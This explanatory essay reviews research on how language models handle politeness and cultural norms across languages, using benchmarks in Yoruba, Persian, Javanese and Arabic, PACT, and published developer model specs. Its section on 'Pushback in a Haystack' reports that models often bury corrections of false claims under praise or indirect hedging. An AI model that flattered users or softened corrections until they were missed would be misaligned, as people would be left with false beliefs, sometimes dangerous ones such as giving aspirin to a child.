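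The paper's headline gain of up to 11% from politeness comes from only one model, Llama 3, in English, and compares a polite earlier conversation with a rude one.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the Spanish result to a cultural acceptance of direct, expressive talk. That claim is too strong, because no Spanish speaker judged the answers. Several scoring tools, including the readability formula and the grammar checker, were built for English, so the lower scores in Hindi and Spanish may reflect the tools more than the models.

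It is also hard to make an insult equally strong in three languages. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which studied how message wording affects models in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba, is more careful about this. Speakers reviewed its 36 message templates, but according to the paper, the review doesn't show that the templates are equally forceful across languages. The Yoruba reviewers agreed on whether to accept or revise only two of their six templates.

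### Does fluency bring the culture with it?

If models learned a culture along with its language, developers could fill the gaps in the table just by adding more text. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether this happens with values in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic such as same-sex marriage and to write the replies. A separate model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the proportions with real survey results.

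In Google's Gemma models, better language skills were associated with a closer match to local values in all four languages. In OpenAI's models and the open OLMo models, the relationship was inconsistent and sometimes negative. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment needs dedicated work. They studied opinions rather than manners, but the results of extra Persian and Korean training also support this conclusion.

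The Yoruba test shows a different kind of gap. In one question, Ade is sitting down when an elder enters the room and doesn't greet him. The model has to choose whether Ade must greet the elder at once, may wait because the person who enters usually greets first, or must stay silent until the elder acknowledges him. Ade must greet the elder at once, because a younger person always greets an older one first. For each question, one wrong answer is what a general chatbot suggested after the researchers removed the cultural details, and the other is an invented custom.

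| Model | Correct, in English | Correct, in Yoruba | Chose the invented custom, in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 89% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 52% | 38% |

The models knew most of these norms but used them less reliably in Yoruba than in English. On *taarof*, by contrast, models scored much better in Persian than in English. The most likely reason is that models read Persian well enough for a Persian prompt to bring up the cultural norms, while their weak Yoruba lowers their scores. The tests also differed in format. The Persian one asked models to write a reply, and the Yoruba one offered three choices.

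GPT-5 got only seven of the 65 questions wrong in Yoruba, and in six of those it chose the invented custom over the general answer, which doesn't look like a Western default. But with so few questions, a handful of confusing translations could explain the whole drop.

Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, draws on more than 50 papers to explain why covering a language doesn't mean covering a culture. A shared script and similar words help a model transfer skills from one language to another, but it doesn't learn from them what is rude. Tests translated from English can hide this problem because they reflect English assumptions about what is worth asking. For example, automatically translated data proved inadequate for testing cultural awareness in Danish, and data from native speakers worked better.

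Bagheri Nezhad calls training data necessary but insufficient, and argues that results also depend on who writes the examples and who checks them. This fits the Yoruba results, where the models needed both better Yoruba and knowledge of the norm.

### What a country label hides

Adding languages to the table would still not show the variation within each one. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology. Of these papers, 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture, 40% reported covering too few cultures, and 28% reported missing variation within groups. Bagheri Nezhad cites a later survey of 105 benchmarks that found the same focus on majority populations and national categories.

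A country label is more informative when the countries' averages are further apart. In the invented example, with averages of 9 for Japan and 5 for the United States and a spread of 3, a randomly chosen American would use more markers than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 17% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve. If the averages were 9 and 8, the figure would be 41%, so using the label to guess which person uses more markers would be right only 59% of the time. A cultural profile that helps distinguish Japanese people from Americans could therefore be nearly useless for two neighbouring countries with similar norms.

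Regional variation is the most obvious difference that a language label can obscure. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that politeness probably differs between Spain and Mexico, although their data groups all Spanish together. Cohere notes that models tend to associate French with France, even for users elsewhere. The training data is also skewed toward particular countries, with Portuguese text coming mainly from Brazil.

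Arabic is further divided between Modern Standard Arabic, which people use for formal writing, and the regional dialects they mostly speak. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) points out that most tests use the standard form. A model that declines a friend's dinner invitation in Modern Standard Arabic could get every word right and still sound like an official letter. *ADAB* includes Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi texts, and its annotators judged each by the conventions of its own dialect.

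Religion can matter within a single language too. Sijan and colleagues found that models mixed up the kinship terms of different religious communities in Bangladesh. This is a problem of politeness as well as vocabulary, because Bangla speakers also use these terms to address people who aren't relatives.

Diaspora communities don't fit country labels well either. On *taarof*, heritage speakers scored about midway between native speakers and non-Iranians, so neither "Iran" nor "United States" would describe the manners of a heritage speaker in Los Angeles.

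These tests usually include age as part of the scenario, such as a younger person greeting an elder, and less often compare raters from different generations. Class gets even less attention. Zhou and colleagues point out that sociolinguists once relied on broad categories such as class and gender, found them too coarse, and turned to studying smaller communities and then how people use language to present themselves. Even within one culture, someone may speak differently to a grandparent than at work.

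Zhou and colleagues also warn about learning culture from what people write about it. Their example is the word "pop", which many people in the American Midwest use for fizzy drinks. A system that collects statements like "Midwesterners say pop" learns folklore about Midwesterners rather than how they talk. They conclude that this method can only learn stereotypes.

That is a good reason to distrust rules such as "Japanese people never say no". It is a weaker objection to training on refusals that Japanese employees wrote, since those record what people did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this work should aim for localisation, which means fitting a system to particular users and settings. For example, a developer could collect emails from one kind of workplace in Osaka without claiming that they represent Japan as a whole.

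### Models built for a region

Developers of regional and multilingual models may be better placed to teach these norms. Cohere, which builds multilingual models, says that culturally aware AI would adjust its formality and directness to the user's culture. This is an aim, and the survey behind it doesn't test whether Cohere's own models do so. AI Singapore, which develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia, used native speakers for human evaluation, annotation and translation in its benchmark, *SEA-HELM* (2025). Native speakers can check whether a model follows local manners, but their involvement doesn't show that the models have learned to do so.

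The Indonesian languages Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese have separate vocabulary for formal and casual speech. In Sundanese, for example, "want" is *badé* when speaking to a boss and *arék* when speaking to a friend. *LoraxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 20 Indonesian languages, includes both styles for all three languages.

Farhansyah and colleagues tested SahabatAI, a family of models adapted for Indonesian and local languages, on the four Javanese speech levels. One version, built on Gemma 2 9B, correctly identified the speech level of 47.5% of sentences, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary Gemma 2. Always choosing the most common level would have been right about 35% of the time.

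When writing dialogue between people of different status, SahabatAI chose the right level 41% of the time for the first speaker and 59% for the second, about the same as Gemma 2's 43% and 58%. The extra training apparently helped the model recognise the levels but not choose the right one. Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asia, was worse than SahabatAI at recognising levels but did best for the first speaker, at 49%, though that lead could be chance because there were only 160 conversations.

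In the Arabic test, the regional models Fanar and ALLaM did poorly at sorting texts by politeness. Their best F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, were 0.31 and 0.55, compared with 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude scored only 0.29 with one example or none in the prompt, and Fanar also scored 0.29 with three examples. A model that labelled every text "neutral" would score 0.29 if about three-quarters of the texts were neutral. These results may therefore reflect trouble with the task's format as much as weakness in judging Arabic politeness.

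MARBERT, a much smaller model pretrained on Arabic social media, scored 0.86 after fine-tuning on *ADAB*'s labelled texts. A multilingual model with the same fine-tuning scored 0.83, so the Arabic pretraining added little. Such labels could help train a model to write, but *ADAB*'s texts are online comments, posts and reviews. Training a model to write a refusal to a boss in Cairo would require different examples.

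## Whose norms should a model follow, and when should politeness give way?

Suppose a Korean engineer asks a model, in English, to write an English email telling a Dutch manager that the team can't make Friday's release date. Even with better training data, the model would still have to decide whose norms to use. There are at least five possible defaults. The wordings below are invented and a little exaggerated.

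| Default | How the email might put it |
|---|---|
| Norms of the prompt's language | Thanks so much for putting this plan together! I'm a bit worried about Friday, though. |
| Norms of the user's country | I'm sorry to trouble you when you are so busy. Friday may be a little difficult. |
| Norms of the recipient | Friday isn't realistic. Testing needs three more days. |
| The user's own habits | Sorry, Friday won't work :( Is Wednesday ok? |
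| One house style for everyone | I wanted to flag a potential concern about the timeline. Happy to explore alternatives! |

The prompt's language is the easiest of these to detect, but it is little help here. English is probably a second language for both people, so following "English" norms would mostly mean following American ones. The engineer's country would be a better guide if the email were going to Seoul. But a Dutch manager might take "a little difficult" at face value and keep the date.

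Following the engineer's own habits would keep the email recognisably theirs, but years of writing to Korean bosses may not have prepared them for a Dutch one, and a new user has no history for the model to learn from. With a house style, the model doesn't have to guess about anybody, but the style has its own norms, and everyone who doesn't share them has to adjust.

For this email, the model should mostly follow the recipient's norms, because the manager has to understand the message for the date to move. But the manager may not be a typical Dutch speaker, a Korean director may be copied in, and the engineer may feel rude sending two blunt sentences. A sensible compromise is to open with an apology for the engineer's sake and then state the problem clearly for the manager: "I'm sorry to raise this so late, but Friday isn't realistic. Testing needs three more days."

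When the model gives its own answer instead of drafting a message, the user is the recipient, so the choice is mainly between the user's norms and the house style.

### When the user dislikes the norm

A compromise is harder to find when the user doesn't want to follow the local norm at all. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) gives the example of someone who values honesty and asks whether to correct a coworker in public, in a place where people expect indirect feedback. Its benchmark, PACT, tests whether models favor the user's values or the local norm.

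The researchers started with about 6,640 social situations from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a collection of cultural knowledge based on Wikipedia. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote a plausible personal preference that conflicted with the norm. In India, for instance, guests often wait for the host before eating, but this guest would rather start while the food is hot. The researchers varied the age and gender of both people, and whether they came from the same country, nearby countries or distant ones. In each of the resulting 318,720 test items, a model had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

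The six models differed a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4 mini. Mistral 7B almost always followed the norm, even when both people in the scene would rather have ignored it. The models allowed preferences about style, identity, health or direct communication more often than those about habit or convenience.

Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1 point for age and 0.7 for gender. Part of that gap may arise because the test has many countries but only two age groups and two genders. The direction of the shift is more worrying than its size. Models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and held people to the norm more often in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. In the same setting, they also generally gave a Western actor more freedom than one from South Asia or the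 Middle East.

Some countries may really be stricter than others, which could justify part of the first difference. The second seems hard to justify. If a model treated requests about wording the same way, an Australian who asked for a blunt email would get one, while a Pakistani who made the same request would get advice about respect.

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of these situations. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. They disagreed with one another most about situations in their own country. This may be because people who know a culture well see more exceptions to its norms than outsiders do. A Korean engineer's or a model's idea of how the Dutch talk may therefore be cruder than the Dutch manager's.

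The models often picked the majority's answer but were poor at identifying which situations people disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. Telling a model to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably help. One test measured how far models were from the share of people who put the preference first. This instruction reduced the average error from 18.8 to 14.6 points for Qwen and from 27.8 to 21.7 for OLMo, but increased it from 9.2 to 12.8 for DeepSeek.

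PACT has some weaknesses as a guide to politeness. It concerns what people do more than how they phrase things, it is entirely in English, and its two options don't allow a compromise like the engineer's email. About an eighth of its situations come from NormAd's "neutral" stories, which were unrelated to their original rules, so GPT-4o had to infer norms for them.

### The trouble with guessing who someone is

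A model that adapts automatically often has to work from thin evidence, such as a name, a spelling or a currency. Suppose it guesses from a name that a user is Korean and is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that 65% of Korean users want a heavily softened draft, compared with 35% of everyone else. The softened draft would then suit:

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59%

It would be wrong for the other 41%, some of whom might reasonably resent the assumption. A Korean American who has never worked in Korea could get apologetic drafts because of their surname. Even when a model guesses someone's country correctly, that person may not like its conventions, and a model that keeps recommending them can add to the pressure to conform.

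Users may also feel that the model is mimicking them. People adjust to one another's speech, usually without noticing, but someone from Lagos who gets an answer full of Nigerian slang may feel that the model is doing an impression of a Nigerian. Copying a dialect, an accent or someone's mistakes in a second language carries the most risk. Adding an apology where the reader would expect one is much less conspicuous, so a model could adapt its manners without imitating the way the user speaks.

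Despite these objections, a developer who chooses one fixed style is still choosing norms for everyone, and people whose norms are furthest from that default lose the most. Some adaptation requires no guess about the user. The engineer mentioned a Dutch manager, so the model can use that fact without drawing conclusions from the engineer's name. It can also state its assumption in a short note: "I've kept this direct for a Dutch reader. I can make it more formal."

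Letting users choose the norms gives them more control but also more work. The engineer may have asked for help because they don't know what a Dutch manager expects, and they can't learn that from a menu of profiles. The work also falls unequally, since an American who likes the default never has to open the menu. A "Korean workplace" profile can also be inaccurate even when the user chooses it freely, because it is based on somebody else's idea of a Korean workplace.

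A model should adapt most readily to what the user has said about the reader and their relationship, and least readily to its guesses about the user's identity. If the user asks for a different tone, that request should override both.

### Recognising that norms vary

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, argue that teaching models one culture after another is the wrong goal. They support this with a thought experiment about an octopus, adapted from one by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

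Two pairs of friends, split between two islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns each pair's patterns without understanding a word. It then cuts the cable and answers the people on one island in their friends' place. All goes well until another shipwreck brings a third pair, whose shared history the octopus has never observed. It has four options:

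- It can refuse to answer the newcomers, which denies them a service the others have.
- It can answer them as if they were one of the old pairs. Saha and colleagues compare this to how models now treat less documented cultures.
- It can stop answering at set times to listen and learn, much as developers fine-tune models on new cultural data. New people may still arrive between lessons.
- It can notice that the newcomers are different, keep the conversation going, and learn their patterns from as few messages as possible.

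Only the fourth option shows what Saha and colleagues call meta-cultural competence, which has two parts. The first, variational awareness, is knowing that an answer depends on culture even without knowing every culture's answer. They think developers must train this into the model. The second is the ability to explain the system's assumptions and find out what it is missing. This ability depends on the whole product, including how it asks questions.

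Some argue that no training set could be complete, because region, age, religion, occupation and other traits combine into countless small cultures that keep changing. Almost everyone belongs to some group with little data. If a person belongs to ten such groups and each has an independent 20% chance of being poorly covered, the chance that at least one is poorly covered is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

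The arithmetic is right, but it makes the problem look bigger than it is for politeness. Saha and colleagues count dog lovers from Albuquerque as an example of a culture, but those dog lovers presumably turn down invitations much as their neighbours do. A model needs to learn only the differences that affect how people speak, and there are far fewer of these than there are groups.

Variational awareness is at least measurable. Saha and colleagues use entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain of one answer and higher when it is unsure:

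H = −Σ p(answer) × log₂ p(answer)

About two-thirds of countries drive on the right. If a question about driving doesn't name a country, the entropy of a model's answers should be about 0.92 bits. If the question names Kenya, where people drive on the left, the entropy should drop to 0.

Suppose half of all refusals to a boss open with an apology, but 90% of Japanese ones do. Mentioning Japan should then reduce the entropy of a model's prediction about whether a refusal opens with an apology from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If the entropy fell to 0, the model would be treating a tendency as a strict rule. If people in another country were evenly split, naming that country shouldn't reduce the entropy at all.

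In a small demonstration, Saha and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 25 questions about everyday life, with and without the names of five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for only 24% of the questions about Iran. The best results, for India and the United States, were only 48%. The model is old and small, and the questions covered topics such as driving and units of measurement, so the result mainly shows how such a test would work.

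The argument for learned defaults is that a model can't always find out what it needs by asking. The engineer can explain what they want to say and how formal they like to be, but may not know how a Dutch manager would read it. If the user doesn't know the recipient's norms, the model has to know them already. The model also needs some knowledge to ask a useful question, and it has no time to ask one when translating live.

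Saha and colleagues accept part of this. They describe culture as a good first guess when a system has no information about a user, to be revised as it gets more. They call relying on cultural knowledge alone short-sighted, but say they don't discuss that position in detail. For politeness, a model seems to need both learned norms, to make a good first guess, and variational awareness, to detect when that guess is likely to be wrong.

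### Corrections that readers miss

Unlike the polite and blunt emails discussed so far, a model's polite and blunt ways of telling someone they are mistaken don't always carry the same information. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

The researchers turned exam questions into 2,685 false statements, such as that sunspots increase every hundred years. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asking for search terms for an exam or a professor asking for academic papers mentioned the statement as if it were correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash labeled phrases in the answers as explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise or confirmation.

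When students and professors asked for material, models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most answers that pushed back did so only indirectly. Across all languages, 29.4% of answers to these requests mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually with the agreeable part first. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed them in 60.1% of its answers.

The researchers note that the indirectness fits the usual description of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba speakers as high-context communicators. But the models don't seem to have simply learned local norms. Five of the seven used the most praise in Hindi, although linguists have found praise more restrained in South Asia than in the United States. Models may also hedge more in languages they handle less well. The labels add some uncertainty, since Gemini agreed with native speakers least often about indirect pushback.

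The researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese to see whether readers notice these corrections. They all rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's answer to each. Participants saw one of four kinds of answer: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made people more sceptical. Even then, many missed the point:

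| Share of final ratings that called the statement inaccurate | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| After indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| After explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Length is probably part of the problem. The models' answers averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

Chinese speakers responded differently. Only answers that affirmed first and then pushed back indirectly significantly changed their beliefs. Gentler corrections may work better in Chinese, but there were only about 25 people per condition, the Chinese speakers had more education than the other groups, and each language used different statements. The study had no Hindi or Yoruba readers because the models' answers in those languages didn't consistently sound natural. It is still unknown whether speakers of those languages understand the indirect corrections.

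### When indirect correction is good manners

An indirect correction is good manners if the reader understands it. A Japanese colleague who hears "it may be difficult" knows that the answer is no, so the speaker has been both tactful and clear. But a reader who misses the hint doesn't get the information they asked for.

The English results give a rough idea of the trade-off. Explicit refutation produced 18 more correct ratings per 100 than indirect pushback. If it also offended 20 more readers per 100, it would still be worth using whenever a false belief did more than 1.1 times as much harm as the offence. If readers in another culture understood hints as well as plain statements, hints would be the better choice because they would offend fewer people.

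A missed hint can do the most damage in medicine. Suppose a parent asks how much aspirin to give a six-year-old with flu, because the child's grandmother recommends it. Doctors advise against this because aspirin is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage a child's brain and liver. A model might answer that aspirin is a trusted remedy for fever, that the grandmother clearly cares, and that some doctors now favour alternatives. Each of these statements is defensible, but the parent could easily miss the hint and give the child aspirin.

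A better answer opens with "Please don't give him aspirin. It can cause a rare but very serious illness in children with flu." It can then explain that aspirin for children was once common advice, so the grandmother's suggestion is understandable. It can also tell the parent to ask a pharmacist or doctor about a safer medicine. This protects the grandmother's face and leaves no doubt about the aspirin. In Hindi or Korean, the model could use respectful verb forms and say more about the grandmother's good intentions, as long as the warning stayed near the top.

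A model correcting a mistake should be gentle with the person who made it but state the facts plainly. Hedges such as "some doctors prefer" are risky because they also express real doubt, so a reader can't tell whether the model is being tactful or the evidence is mixed. Brown and Levinson also expected people to speak bluntly when danger is urgent. A hint may be enough for a mistake about sunspots in casual conversation, but a student about to sit an exam needs an explicit correction.

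Although models sometimes correct people less in Hindi than in English, *Pushback in a Haystack* cites an earlier study in which they corrected false assumptions in health questions more often in Hindi. The paper also reports that models corrected people more often when their answers were made to begin with "Wait a minute" or its equivalent in the user's language. This often reduced praise and hedging too, but sometimes made models object to true statements.

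### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In a summary of its document, the Model Spec, OpenAI describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says it is adaptable. This default is a house style, and people in different cultures may disagree about what sounds warm.

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) promises to be more open when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, for example through hidden instructions or because of local laws. The examples don't include local manners, but if a hidden instruction made ChatGPT more deferential to users in one country, the same principle would seem to require OpenAI to tell them.

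OpenAI also tests how closely its models follow the document, including its guidance on personality and tone. Overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. An overall score can't show whether a model's tone suits readers in Seoul as well as it suits readers in Chicago.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it counts deliberately vague answers given to placate people as a breach of honesty. By default, Claude replies in the user's language, and users can ask for harsh feedback "without diplomatic softening". The document also notes that what is appropriate can vary between regions and cultures, but that passage is about political, religious and other controversial subjects.

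Anthropic also rules out white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike, but this rule covers only what Claude sincerely asserts for itself. Anthropic's rules about harm determine whether Claude may help a user write a polite excuse, such as the "prior engagement" that gets a Korean employee out of dinner with the boss. Claude could therefore draft the refusal, but it shouldn't invent an engagement without telling the user.

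Ritual politeness in the model's own voice is a harder case. Anthropic exempts from its honesty norms statements that both sides know aren't the speaker's real view, as in role-play. By that reasoning, a ritual offer from a model wouldn't deceive a Persian speaker who knows *taarof*. Someone who didn't know the custom might accept the offer, and would have good reason to feel misled on learning that the model didn't mean it.
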